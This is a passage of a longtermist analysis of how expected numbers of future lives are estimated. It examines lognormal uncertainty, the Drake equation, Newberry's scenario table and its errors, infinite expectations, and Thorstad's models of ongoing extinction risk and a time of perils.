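The gap widens quickly because it depends on the square of s. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median, and with two it is 40,000 times the median. Greater uncertainty about a number, equally in both directions, therefore raises its expected value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, make a similar point about the chance that bioweapons cause human extinction. They argue that when a probability seems extremely low, more uncertainty about the estimate typically means more risk. For example, if the median estimate were one in a million, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude,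 the mean would be 14 in a million.

That reasoning works for modest deviations, but the 10^81 is not credible, because a bell curve has no upper limit and most of the factors do. For example, the share of resources spent on minds has a median of 1% and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so by the formula its mean is 400 times all the resources there are. The curve gives a 16% chance that the share is above 100%. If every such outcome is counted as 100%, the mean share falls to 22%.

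### A physical limit sets the mean

The total number of lives must have a limit as well. Suppose that physics allows at most 10^66 lives, and that every higher outcome in the example counts as 10^66. The chance of reaching the limit is 1.7%, so those outcomes add 1.7 × 10^64 to the mean. All the lower outcomes together add only about 0.5 × 10^64.

| Highest possible number of lives | Chance of reaching it | Median | Mean |
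|---|---|---|---|
| 10^66 | 1.7% | 10^56 | about 10^64 |
| 10^76 | 0.001% | 10^56 | about 10^71 |
| No limit | – | 10^56 | about 10^81 |

Raising the limit by ten orders of magnitude raises the mean by about seven orders of magnitude. The median and the 90% range stay the same because both limits lie above that range. Two people could therefore agree on everything that has a reasonable chance of happening and still disagree about the expected number by a factor of about ten million.

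Their disagreement would be hard to settle. The gain from waiting for a colder universe could alone be anything from nothing to a factor of 10^30, so the limit is uncertain by more than the ten orders of magnitude that separate the first two rows. The probabilities in the table are no better known. They come from the tail of a bell curve, and nobody has evidence about whether the chance of reaching 10^76 is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The choice of curve can matter even more. If the logarithm follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails, then without a limit the mean is infinite, even if the median is still 10^56.

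### When the factors depend on each other

So far we have treated the factors as independent, but some of them probably aren't. A civilisation that computes very efficiently might also be good at making its energy supplies last. If two factors tend to be high together, their errors reinforce each other, and the variance rises by twice the product of their correlation and their two standard deviations. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the logarithms have no linear relation and 1 means they have a perfect increasing one.

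If operations per joule and seconds of output have a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the example rises by 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 6. The standard deviation becomes 5.3, and the 90% range widens from 15 to 17 orders of magnitude. The median stays at 10^56, but the mean without a limit rises by another seven orders of magnitude.

A correlation can also narrow the range. Operations per joule and operations per life both depend on what counts as an operation. Counting single-bit erasures instead of arithmetic on long numbers raises both figures but leaves the number of lives per joule unchanged. Lives per joule is the first figure divided by the second, so a correlation of 0.5 between them reduces the variance by 6 and narrows the 90% range to 13 orders of magnitude.

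Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives the right range only if the factors are perfectly correlated, so that they all raise the total or all lower it. The standard deviations then add up to 10.3 orders of magnitude, and the 90% range is 34 orders of magnitude wide.

The model in Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) multiplies the chance of surviving to each period by the expected population and the average value of a life, then adds up the periods. Sittler calls complete independence between survival and population "obviously unrealistic" but considers approximate independence generally plausible. The exception is a future in which people settle many stars and a disaster at one settlement doesn't threaten the rest. In that future, a large population goes with a low risk of extinction, so multiplying the separate averages underestimates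 the future's value.

### Multiplying averages

Multiplying the averages of two factors gives the average of their product if the factors are uncorrelated on the ordinary scale, rather than the logarithmic one. For any number of factors, independence is enough. Both results hold however uncertain each factor is.

Thorstad gets this condition wrong in a footnote criticising Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by bringing the world's health systems up to international standards. Their formula is C / (N × L × R). C is the price of a century of protection, $250 billion. N is the number of biological extinction events expected in a century without it, L is the number of years of life lost in such an event, 10^16, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes, which they put at 1%. They estimated N from a survey at a conference on catastrophic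 risk, from the dangers of research on pandemic pathogens, and from death tolls in past wars and terrorist attacks. The resulting cost per year of life ranges from 12.5 cents to $1,600. These four orders of magnitude come entirely from N, because C, L and R each have a single value.

If L, N and R are independent, multiplying separate estimates of them gives the average of their product. Thorstad objects that this works only if the product has zero variance, which would make it a known constant. But zero variance is the condition for a different step, replacing the average of 1/(L × N × R) with 1 divided by the average of L × N × R.

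The second step is harmless here, because anyone trying to save as many lives as possible needs the cost divided by the average number of lives saved, not the average cost per life. Suppose a $100 programme is equally likely to save one life or 100 lives. Its cost per life is either $100 or $1, which averages $50.50. But someone who paid for many such programmes would save about 50 lives for each $100, at roughly $2 a life.

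In the same footnote, Thorstad also rightly objects that N and L are inversely correlated, because a future with frequent catastrophes is likely to be short. Suppose, for example, that two cases are equally likely. In one there are 0.02 extinction events per century and 10^13 years of life at stake, and in the other 0.0002 events and 10^15 years. N × L is 2 × 10^11 in both cases, so that is its average. Multiplying the average N by the average L gives 5.1 × 10^12, about 25 times too much. The estimated benefit of the health spending would be too high by the same factor.

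### The Drake equation

The best worked precedent for treating a long product this way comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations there are in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors:

- the number of stars that form each year
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets in each such system
- the fraction of those planets on which life begins
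- the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable
- the number of years for which they stay detectable

People who use the equation usually choose a single best guess for each factor. Many of them get a large number, yet astronomers have found nobody. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from treating the guesses as certain.

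"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a made-up example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance per star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. But when a computer repeatedly draws the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

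The expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is 100 in both versions, because the factors are independent and their averages can simply be multiplied. But in half of the random draws the expected number is below about nine, and in some it is far below one. Multiplying single guesses gives the right mean but doesn't show this spread, so we can't use it to estimate the probability that the galaxy is empty, which we need to judge whether an empty sky is surprising.

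Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real estimates. Published values for the number of civilisations run from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, a range of about 11 orders of magnitude. They split these estimates into their factors, picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100, but the low values extended over more than 30 orders of magnitude. The chance of fewer than one civilisation per galaxy was 30%. The spread of published totals therefore understated even the uncertainty implied by their inputs. This is a reason not to treat the spread of published estimates of future lives as a measure of our uncertainty.

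For their final version they chose the distributions themselves. Six of the factors vary by between one and eight orders of magnitude. The seventh, the chance that life begins on a habitable planet, depends on chemistry that nobody understands, and they gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a median of one origin of life per planet. The results were:

| | Random picks from published values | Distributions chosen by Sandberg and colleagues |
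|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance of fewer than one per galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The 50 orders of magnitude are a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Assuming that life begins 10 billion times more easily hardly changes the result, because the low tail spans far more than 10 orders of magnitude. Setting the other six factors to the most optimistic published values still leaves a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation per galaxy. The calculation treats the factors as uncorrelated. The origins of life on different planets might be linked, because life could spread between planets or bursts of gamma rays could sterilise many at once, but allowing for this had only a modest effect.

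Their distribution has two humps on a logarithmic scale, one for a universe where life begins easily and one for a universe where it almost never does, so it isn't lognormal. A product of independent factors approaches a lognormal as the number of factors grows, but this one has only seven, and one is far more uncertain than the rest. An estimate of future lives could have several humps for the same reason, depending, for instance, on whether digital minds are possible, and the smooth curve in the example above wouldn't show them.

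The precedent also applies only partly to future lives. The Fermi paradox depends on the chance that the galaxy is empty, and the long tail of low values makes that chance large. The case for reducing existential risk depends on the expected number of lives, and a low tail barely affects a mean. When Sandberg and colleagues accounted for a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, the median number of civilisations in our galaxy fell from 0.32 to about 10^-15, but the mean fell only from 27 million to 19 million.

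They also found that our failure to detect aliens is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct, although some writers take it as a sign that civilisations usually destroy themselves. Evidence that a product is small should mostly lower the estimate of whichever factor was most uncertain beforehand. Depending on which observations they used, the median chance that life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of two at most. The evidence for early extinction would become stronger if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence to less than about seven orders of magnitude and astronomers still found no aliens.

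## Why does the largest scenario set the expected number?

The mean of a lognormal curve can lie far out in the upper tail, and the expected number from a list of scenarios behaves similarly. A scenario with a billion times as many lives as another adds more to the expected number unless it is at least a billion times less likely. It is hard to defend such a low probability for anything physics allows, so the largest scenario usually accounts for nearly all of the expected number.

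### Newberry's scenarios

Newberry considers four settings, in which humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System, settles the Milky Way or spreads through the affectable universe. For each setting, he estimates how many centuries humanity would last. He multiplies this by the carrying capacity, which is the number of lives the region's resources could support per century. He does the same for digital minds.

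The Earth figures have the most evidence behind them. Our species has survived for more than 200,000 years, which limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes can be. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. Newberry draws here on Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who think the true risk is probably lower still, so he takes 87,000 years as a low figure for the time we have left. Other comparisons suggest a longer future. Hominin species lasted about a million years on average, mammal species last one to ten million, and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on a million years.

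These comparisons leave out the dangers that people create for themselves. Newberry thinks such dangers hardly lower the average, since they can take at most a million years off his estimate, while a civilisation that learned to protect itself might add hundreds of millions. His view is reasonable if the risk has a fair chance of eventually becoming very low. If it stayed at even 1% per century for ever, the expected duration would be about 10,000 years.

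He uses a population of 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100. Most published estimates of how many people the Earth could support are above four billion, and some are in the trillions. Eleven billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries comes to about 10^14, or 100 trillion.

There is less evidence to go on beyond the Earth, because no other species has left its planet. For the Solar System, Newberry treats every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years. The upper limit is roughly when the Sun will leave its main stage of life. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so he multiplies the Earth's population by two billion to get 2 × 10^19 people at a time. The total is about 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

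The upper limit largely determines this average. If each order of magnitude between the limits were equally likely instead, the median duration would fall from 2.5 billion years to about 70 million, but the average would fall only to about 590 million.

For the Milky Way, the upper limit is about ten trillion years from now, when stars almost stop forming. Newberry halves the resulting average to 2.5 trillion years to allow for vacuum collapse, the possibility that empty space is unstable and will one day change into a state in which nothing we know could exist. Spreading to other galaxies adds resources but no time, because star formation ends everywhere at about the same date.

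His assumptions about digital minds are more conservative than Bostrom's. He assumes that each mind uses about as much power as a human brain, 12 to 20 watts, and that together they use only 1% of the available energy. On these assumptions, the Sun could run about 10^23 minds at once, compared with 10^29 on Bostrom's.

The last column below, which is not Newberry's, gives the credence (degree of belief) at which a scenario alone would add 10^30 lives to the expected number.

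| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Lives | Credence that adds 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, judging by our species' own age | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 | – |
| Earth, judging by hominins or mammals | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | – |
| Earth, judging by mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 | – |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | – |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | – |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 1 |
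| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^-6 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10^-15 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^-15 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 | 10^-24 |

### Do the totals add up?

Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, and it does. One of the smaller errors is that he gives the two largest settings the same duration in his text but durations that differ by a factor of ten in his table.

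A larger error affects the estimate for biological people in the Milky Way. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10^19 people, by the number of stars, 10^11. That gives 2 × 10^30, but he reports 10^25. Correcting this raises the total for the biological Milky Way from 10^36 to about 10^41, and the total for the affectable universe from 10^45 to about 10^50. The error also exaggerates how far digital minds outnumber biological people. The ratio appears to be a billion to one in the two largest settings, but only about ten thousand to one in the two smaller ones.

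Another problem has the opposite effect, making the biological totals too high. They assume that every star shines as brightly as the Sun for 2.5 trillion years, about 250 times the Sun's whole lifetime, but the stars that last for trillions of years are very faint. Correcting this would divide the biological totals for the Milky Way and beyond by 100 or more. The correction matters much less for the digital totals, which assume that only 1% of the energy is used.

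These corrections matter less than how Newberry uses the table. His main estimate is around 10^30 expected future lives, the same number as in the row for a digital Solar System. But an expected number has to include the larger scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of biological people filling the Milky Way would alone add 10^30 expected lives. So would a 10^-24 chance of the largest scenario, which is about the chance of tossing 80 heads in a row.

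Newberry clearly believes the chances are better than that. He finds expansion to other stars highly plausible once humanity has settled the Solar System, and he thinks it unduly sceptical to call travel between galaxies nearly impossible. If those opinions amount to even a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest scenario, the expected number is at least 10^45. The 10^30 is therefore far below the expected number his own reasoning supports. It makes more sense as an answer to someone who accepts digital minds but won't consider settlement beyond the Solar System.

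He also considers an extremely conservative reader, who is sure that humanity will never settle the Milky Way or anything larger and gives the Solar System a chance of 1 in 10,000. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital minds, which are a billion times as efficient as biological people. The Earth contributes about 10^14 lives and the Solar System 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23. Digital minds add a tenth of one percent, since 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^-3. The expected number is about 10^23.

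Newberry gives 10^28, which doesn't follow from the inputs he lists unless his model includes a step he doesn't describe. It is ten times the number of biological lives there would be in the Solar System if its settlement were certain. The correct figure, 10^23, is a billion times the Earth's total, so it still supports his broader point that a sceptic should expect a vast future. But almost all of it comes from a scenario to which the sceptic gives a 1 in 10,000 chance.

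### Why pessimism barely lowers the average

Greaves and MacAskill reproduce six of Newberry's rows, including the mistaken capacity for the Milky Way, and explain why the largest scenario sets the expected number. A 50% chance that no more people will ever live only halves the expected number. But if you expected ten billion lives per century for a million years, and then assigned a 1% chance to a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, the expected number would rise by a factor of 100.

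Their main example is a 0.01% credence that biological humans settle the Milky Way and fill it to capacity. With Newberry's estimate of 10^36 lives for that scenario, this adds 10^32 lives to the expected number. Dividing the other 99.99% differently among smaller scenarios hardly changes the total. Even if all of it went to a Solar System full of digital minds, the total would rise by only 1%.

To show that credences of this size are reasonable, they ask us to imagine looking into the future and finding that our descendants have spread across many solar systems, and to consider whether this would surprise us as much as winning the lottery. Most people would probably be less surprised, so their credence should be higher than the odds of a lottery win. This is a fair test for ordinary small probabilities, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a credence should be 10^-15 or 10^-24, because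 nobody has a feel for the difference.

A smaller scenario can set the expected number if credences fall faster than the numbers of lives rise. In Newberry's table, the affectable universe holds a billion times as many digital minds as the Milky Way. Someone who thinks that a civilisation filling the galaxy has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the rest would get most of their expected number from the galaxy. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence about engineering in the remote future, and just as hard to show that the chance is, say, one in a thousand.

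The list of scenarios also has no natural end, so the "largest scenario" is only the largest that somebody has thought of and decided to include. If waiting for a colder universe allowed 10^30 times as much computing, we could add a scenario with 10^84 lives. It would add more to the expected number than Newberry's largest scenario does, as long as our credence in it was more than 10^-30 times our credence in Newberry's.

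### Main, low and restricted estimates

Greaves and MacAskill don't use 10^32 in the rest of their argument. They work with three much smaller numbers.

| Estimate | Expected lives | A credence that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10^24 | 1 in 1,000 for biological people across the Solar System |
| Low | 10^18 | 1 in a billion for biological people across the Solar System |
| Restricted | 10^14 | Certainty that humanity stays on Earth, without digital minds, and lasts about a million years |

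They give the second and third of these explanations themselves. They don't derive the main estimate from particular credences, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of biological people filling the Milky Way would also produce it. They believe any reasonable estimate must be substantially higher than 10^24, but they don't argue for a higher figure because it would make little difference to their conclusions.

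The two lower figures address a different worry, that the case for strong longtermism might depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios if 10^24 were the only estimate. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with readers who distrust arguments that depend on such credences.

The low estimate does little to resolve this worry. At least 99.99% of it comes from a one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, so it depends on a speculative scenario as heavily as the main estimate does and gives that scenario an even smaller probability. Only the restricted estimate avoids this dependence, because it gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds, which Greaves and MacAskill consider overconfident. The restricted estimate of 10^14 is useful for testing whether their argument holds under very unfavourable assumptions, but by their own standards nobody should adopt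 it as their actual expectation.

### When the expected number is infinite

If the list of scenarios is open-ended, the expected number may not be finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. The simplest is to give any probability above zero to a future that never ends. Another is a risk of extinction that declines over time, which can make the expected duration infinite even though the future is certain to end. Most surprisingly, the expected duration can also be infinite when the risk is constant but we don't know how low it is.

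The steps are in Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper about why things that have already lasted a long time often go on to last longer. Suppose that humanity faces a constant hazard rate of k per century. The chance of surviving for t centuries is then e^(−kt), and the average duration is 1/k centuries, which is finite for every k above zero. Now suppose that k is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. Averaging e^(−kt) over that range gives the overall chance of survival:

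S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / Kt

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, and the chance of surviving to time t is then about 1/(Kt). From then on, doubling the time only halves that chance. The expected duration is the area under the survival curve, which is infinite because the area under 1/t grows without limit.

If the maximum hazard rate is 0.2 per century, for example, there is a 90% probability that the rate is between 0.02 and 0.2, and this range adds about 11.5 centuries to the expected duration. Rates between 0.002 and 0.02 have a probability of only 9%, but the future lasts ten times as long on average in that range, so they add another 11.5 centuries. Each tenfold step down adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many steps. The expected duration is therefore infinite, although the median is only eight centuries and every possible future in the calculation eventually ends.

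Ord notes that the result fails if we are sure that the hazard is above some fixed minimum, however small. Newberry cites a best guess of 1 in 10^600 per year for the risk of vacuum collapse. If the hazard in the example can't go below that, the expected duration drops from infinity to about 690,000 years. If instead nothing can last for more than a billion years, it drops to about 7,500 years.

The drop is so large because the area under 1/t grows very slowly. If the population instead grew in proportion to time, the expected number of lives would rise roughly in proportion to the longest duration allowed. Raising that limit from a billion years to ten trillion would multiply the expected number by about 10,000. In both cases, the expected number depends on durations far beyond anything we have evidence about. Ord warns of this problem and adds that some phenomenon missing from the model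 might cut off the extreme values.

Newberry's reply to the Doomsday Argument uses the same mathematics. The Doomsday Argument uses our place in the order of human births to predict how many people will ever live. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in that order, there is a 90% chance that we are not among the first tenth. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so there is a 90% chance that fewer than a trillion ever will. In general, the chance that the final total is more than n times the number so far is 1/n.

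One of Newberry's replies is that this distribution has an infinite mean, so the Doomsday Argument doesn't imply a small expected future. That is true only if the total has no limit. If at most 10^58 people can ever live, the mean is about 11 trillion, well below his 10^14 for a humanity that stays on Earth. His other replies are stronger. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more people, exactly cancels the argument. Even without that assumption, the argument gives only a starting point, which other evidence about the future should change.

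Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue from the speed of light and the physics of information that value has a finite limit, unless our understanding of physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. A commenter in an EA Forum thread on *the upper limit of value* replied that physics might well be wrong in a way that permits infinities, and put the chance of this above 0.1%. Since 0.1% of infinity is infinite, so is the expected value. This is the same reasoning as in the Milky Way example, with infinity in place of 10^36.

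Infinite expectations are hard to compare because, with the usual infinity, a 1% chance of an endless good future has the same expected value as a 99% chance. Ord proposes the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, as a possible remedy. One unit of welfare in every year for ever is worth ω, an infinite number, and doubling the chance of receiving it doubles its expected value. The expected duration in the example above becomes roughly log(ω) years, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω. Using hyperreals makes it possible to rank many infinite prospects, but it doesn't settle what probability to give an endless future, and any positive real probability of ω still outweighs every finite benefit.

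### Quoting a single figure

An expected number of 10^30 future lives mostly reflects the size of the largest scenario counted and the probability assigned to it. The same expected number can also come from very different beliefs. Newberry reaches 10^14 by supposing that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper reaches it as the asteroid example did, from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Newberry's figure is a fair guess at how many people will live, while the *Summary*'s is compatible with a 99.9% chance that humanity dies out within a few centuries.

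An expected figure is therefore much more informative when it is given with the scenario that produces it. From "about 10^23, from a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27", readers can see where the number comes from, and anyone who thinks the chance is one in a million can work out that their own figure is 10^21. Readers who want to know how many people will probably live also need the median, because these expected figures don't show that.

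## How small could the expected future be?

Greaves and MacAskill leave space settlement and digital minds out of their restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, but they still assume that humanity lasts about a million years. Critics dispute that assumption. If humanity runs a substantial risk of extinction in every century, or if people keep having too few children to replace themselves, the expected number of future lives falls to tens of billions, a few times the number of people alive today. Bostrom would then be wrong that the numbers are huge whatever their exact size.

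### A risk that never falls

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one century, and cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If period risk is r in every century, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N, and cumulative risk is 1 minus that number. Even small risks accumulate, so at 1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

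To find the expected number of further centuries, add the chance of surviving the first century, the chance of surviving the first two, and so on for ever:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

A risk of 20% per century gives an expected future of four centuries, 1% gives 99 and 0.1% gives 999. Thorstad multiplied these by the number of lives per century in five well-known estimates. Two come from Bostrom's 2013 paper and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and the other three come from Greaves and MacAskill.

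| Estimate | Lives per century | Original total | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

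The 20% figure is close to the estimates of several people who worry about extinction. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by that date. But Newberry cites a much lower median, 1%, from more than 700 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus.

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, Bostrom's "conservative" estimate of 10^16 future lives falls to four billion, about half the number of people now alive. MacAskill's estimate was 500 times as large as Greaves and MacAskill's because he assumed humanity would last 500 times as long. With this continuing risk, the two are practically the same, since humanity would almost certainly go extinct long before the Earth became uninhabitable.

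The two space rows stay enormous only because Thorstad assumes that each region holds its full population from the first century. He knows this is unrealistic and says it favours his opponents. If filling the Solar System instead takes 10,000 years, and we ignore anyone who settles there sooner, the estimate depends on the chance of surviving that long. At a risk of 20% per century, that chance is 0.8^100, or about 1 in 5 billion, so the 4 × 10^19 lives shrink to eight billion. At 0.1% per century, the same delay reduces the total by only a tenth. High risk therefore reduces the space estimates even more than the Earth ones, because settling space takes time.

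Thorstad also uses period risk to criticize Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives for a risk reduction of 10^-8. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, period risk can't exceed about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low.) That is about 100,000 times lower than 20%, so he argues that Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction is actually huge.

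This is only partly right. Bostrom's calculation does require a future in which the risk becomes that low, but whoever reduces the risk today doesn't have to bring that future about. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that later generations keep themselves safe for the whole billion years, then cutting this century's risk by one in 100,000 adds 10^16 × 10^-3 × 10^-5 expected lives, which is the same hundred million. That reduction is a thousand times larger than Bostrom's, but still far smaller than a fall from 20% to two in a million.

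### What is one safer century worth?

If the risk does stay the same for ever, the most anyone can achieve by reducing it now is surprisingly small. Thorstad derives this limit in *High risk, low reward* from the same constant-risk model, which he takes from Ord.

Let v be the value of one century. People who are certain to get through this century can expect this one plus (1 − r)/r more, which adds up to 1/r centuries, worth v/r. The chance of getting through is 1 − r, so the future as a whole is worth (1 − r) × v/r. Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, so the gain is:

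f × r × v/r = f × v

Because r cancels, halving this century's risk adds the same number of expected lives whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save the future, but the future it saves is shorter on average, and the two effects balance exactly. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% adds half a century to the expected future, as does cutting it from 2% to 1%. At ten billion lives per century, either cut adds five billion lives. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would add ten billion, which is the maximum.

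Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points adds fewer expected lives when risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points from this century's risk adds 50 million lives if the risk in every century is 20%, but five billion if it is 0.2%. Campaigners often stress how dangerous this century is, and Thorstad points out that this may help their opponents, because if later centuries are equally dangerous, there is little future to save.

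Later centuries might be worth more than this one, for instance because the population grows. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of a century rises in proportion to time, to its square or to its cube. We would expect cubic growth if settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed. The figures below are multiples of the value of the present century.

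| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Even cubic growth gives only about 605 billion expected lives if the risk is 20% per century, compared with 7.5 × 10^20 if it is 0.02%. With exponential growth, the expected value can be infinite even at 20% risk. This happens if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which takes growth of only 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that exponential growth can't go on for ever. If income per head kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

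An action could also make every later century safer. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it to 18% in all centuries adds five ninths of a century to the expected future. Cutting it to 2% adds 45 centuries, or 450 billion lives. Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today could do this, since an institution founded now would have to last, or leave successors, for millions of years.

Continuing risk from other causes also lowers the value of fighting any one danger. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health programme. On the highest of their three estimates of the biological risk, it costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, if humanity otherwise lasts a million years. When Thorstad includes a 20% risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $250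 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health.

Whether Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a mistake depends on whether they meant their million years as a prediction or as an average. A prediction of a million years is incompatible with a constant risk of 20%, but an average of a million years can be quite cautious, since a 1 in 500 chance of lasting 500 million years is enough to produce it.

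### What if the danger passes?

Many people who think this century is very dangerous also think the danger is temporary. In their view, humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control them, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from Carl Sagan.

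Thorstad models it with N dangerous centuries at risk r, followed by endless centuries at a much lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then helps mainly by making it more likely that humanity reaches the safe period. That gain is:

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe period

The first two factors are the extra chance of surviving this century. The third is the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a 10% cut in this century's risk has the following value, in centuries:

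| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16.)

The danger has to pass soon as well as completely. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and living a long life, and should do a great deal to improve that life. The second would do better to enjoy the days that are left, because they have almost no chance of surviving the year.

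Even a small credence in the time of perils can make the expected number of future lives large. If you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century for ever, and 1% sure that it is one in a million per century, then with ten billion lives per century the first possibility contributes about 4 × 10^10 lives. The second would mean 10^6 centuries × 10^10 lives = 10^16 lives, so at 1% credence it contributes 10^14. The expected number is therefore about 10^14, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, even though you are almost certain that humanity will die out within a few dozen centuries.

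If two dangerous centuries come first, the expected number of future lives falls from 10^14 to 6 × 10^13. Ten dangerous centuries reduce it to 10^13, and fifty reduce it to about a billion, which is too few for the safe future to matter. But anyone who is unsure how long the danger will last has to average over the possibilities, and short periods of danger contribute most of that average.

A small credence in a safe future also raises the expected number of lives added by reducing risk. With two dangerous centuries and the same 1% credence, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 1.6 × 10^12 lives, compared with 10^9 if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. The safe future would contribute less than the dangerous one only if its credence were below about 1 in 250,000.

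### Is there reason to expect a safe future?

Thorstad examines three reasons for believing that the risk will fall, and finds each of them inconclusive.

Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad asks how greater wisdom could cut the risk thousands of times over. International unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens'. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, and even a country with 5% would have at most twenty times as much reason to act if it cared about everyone.

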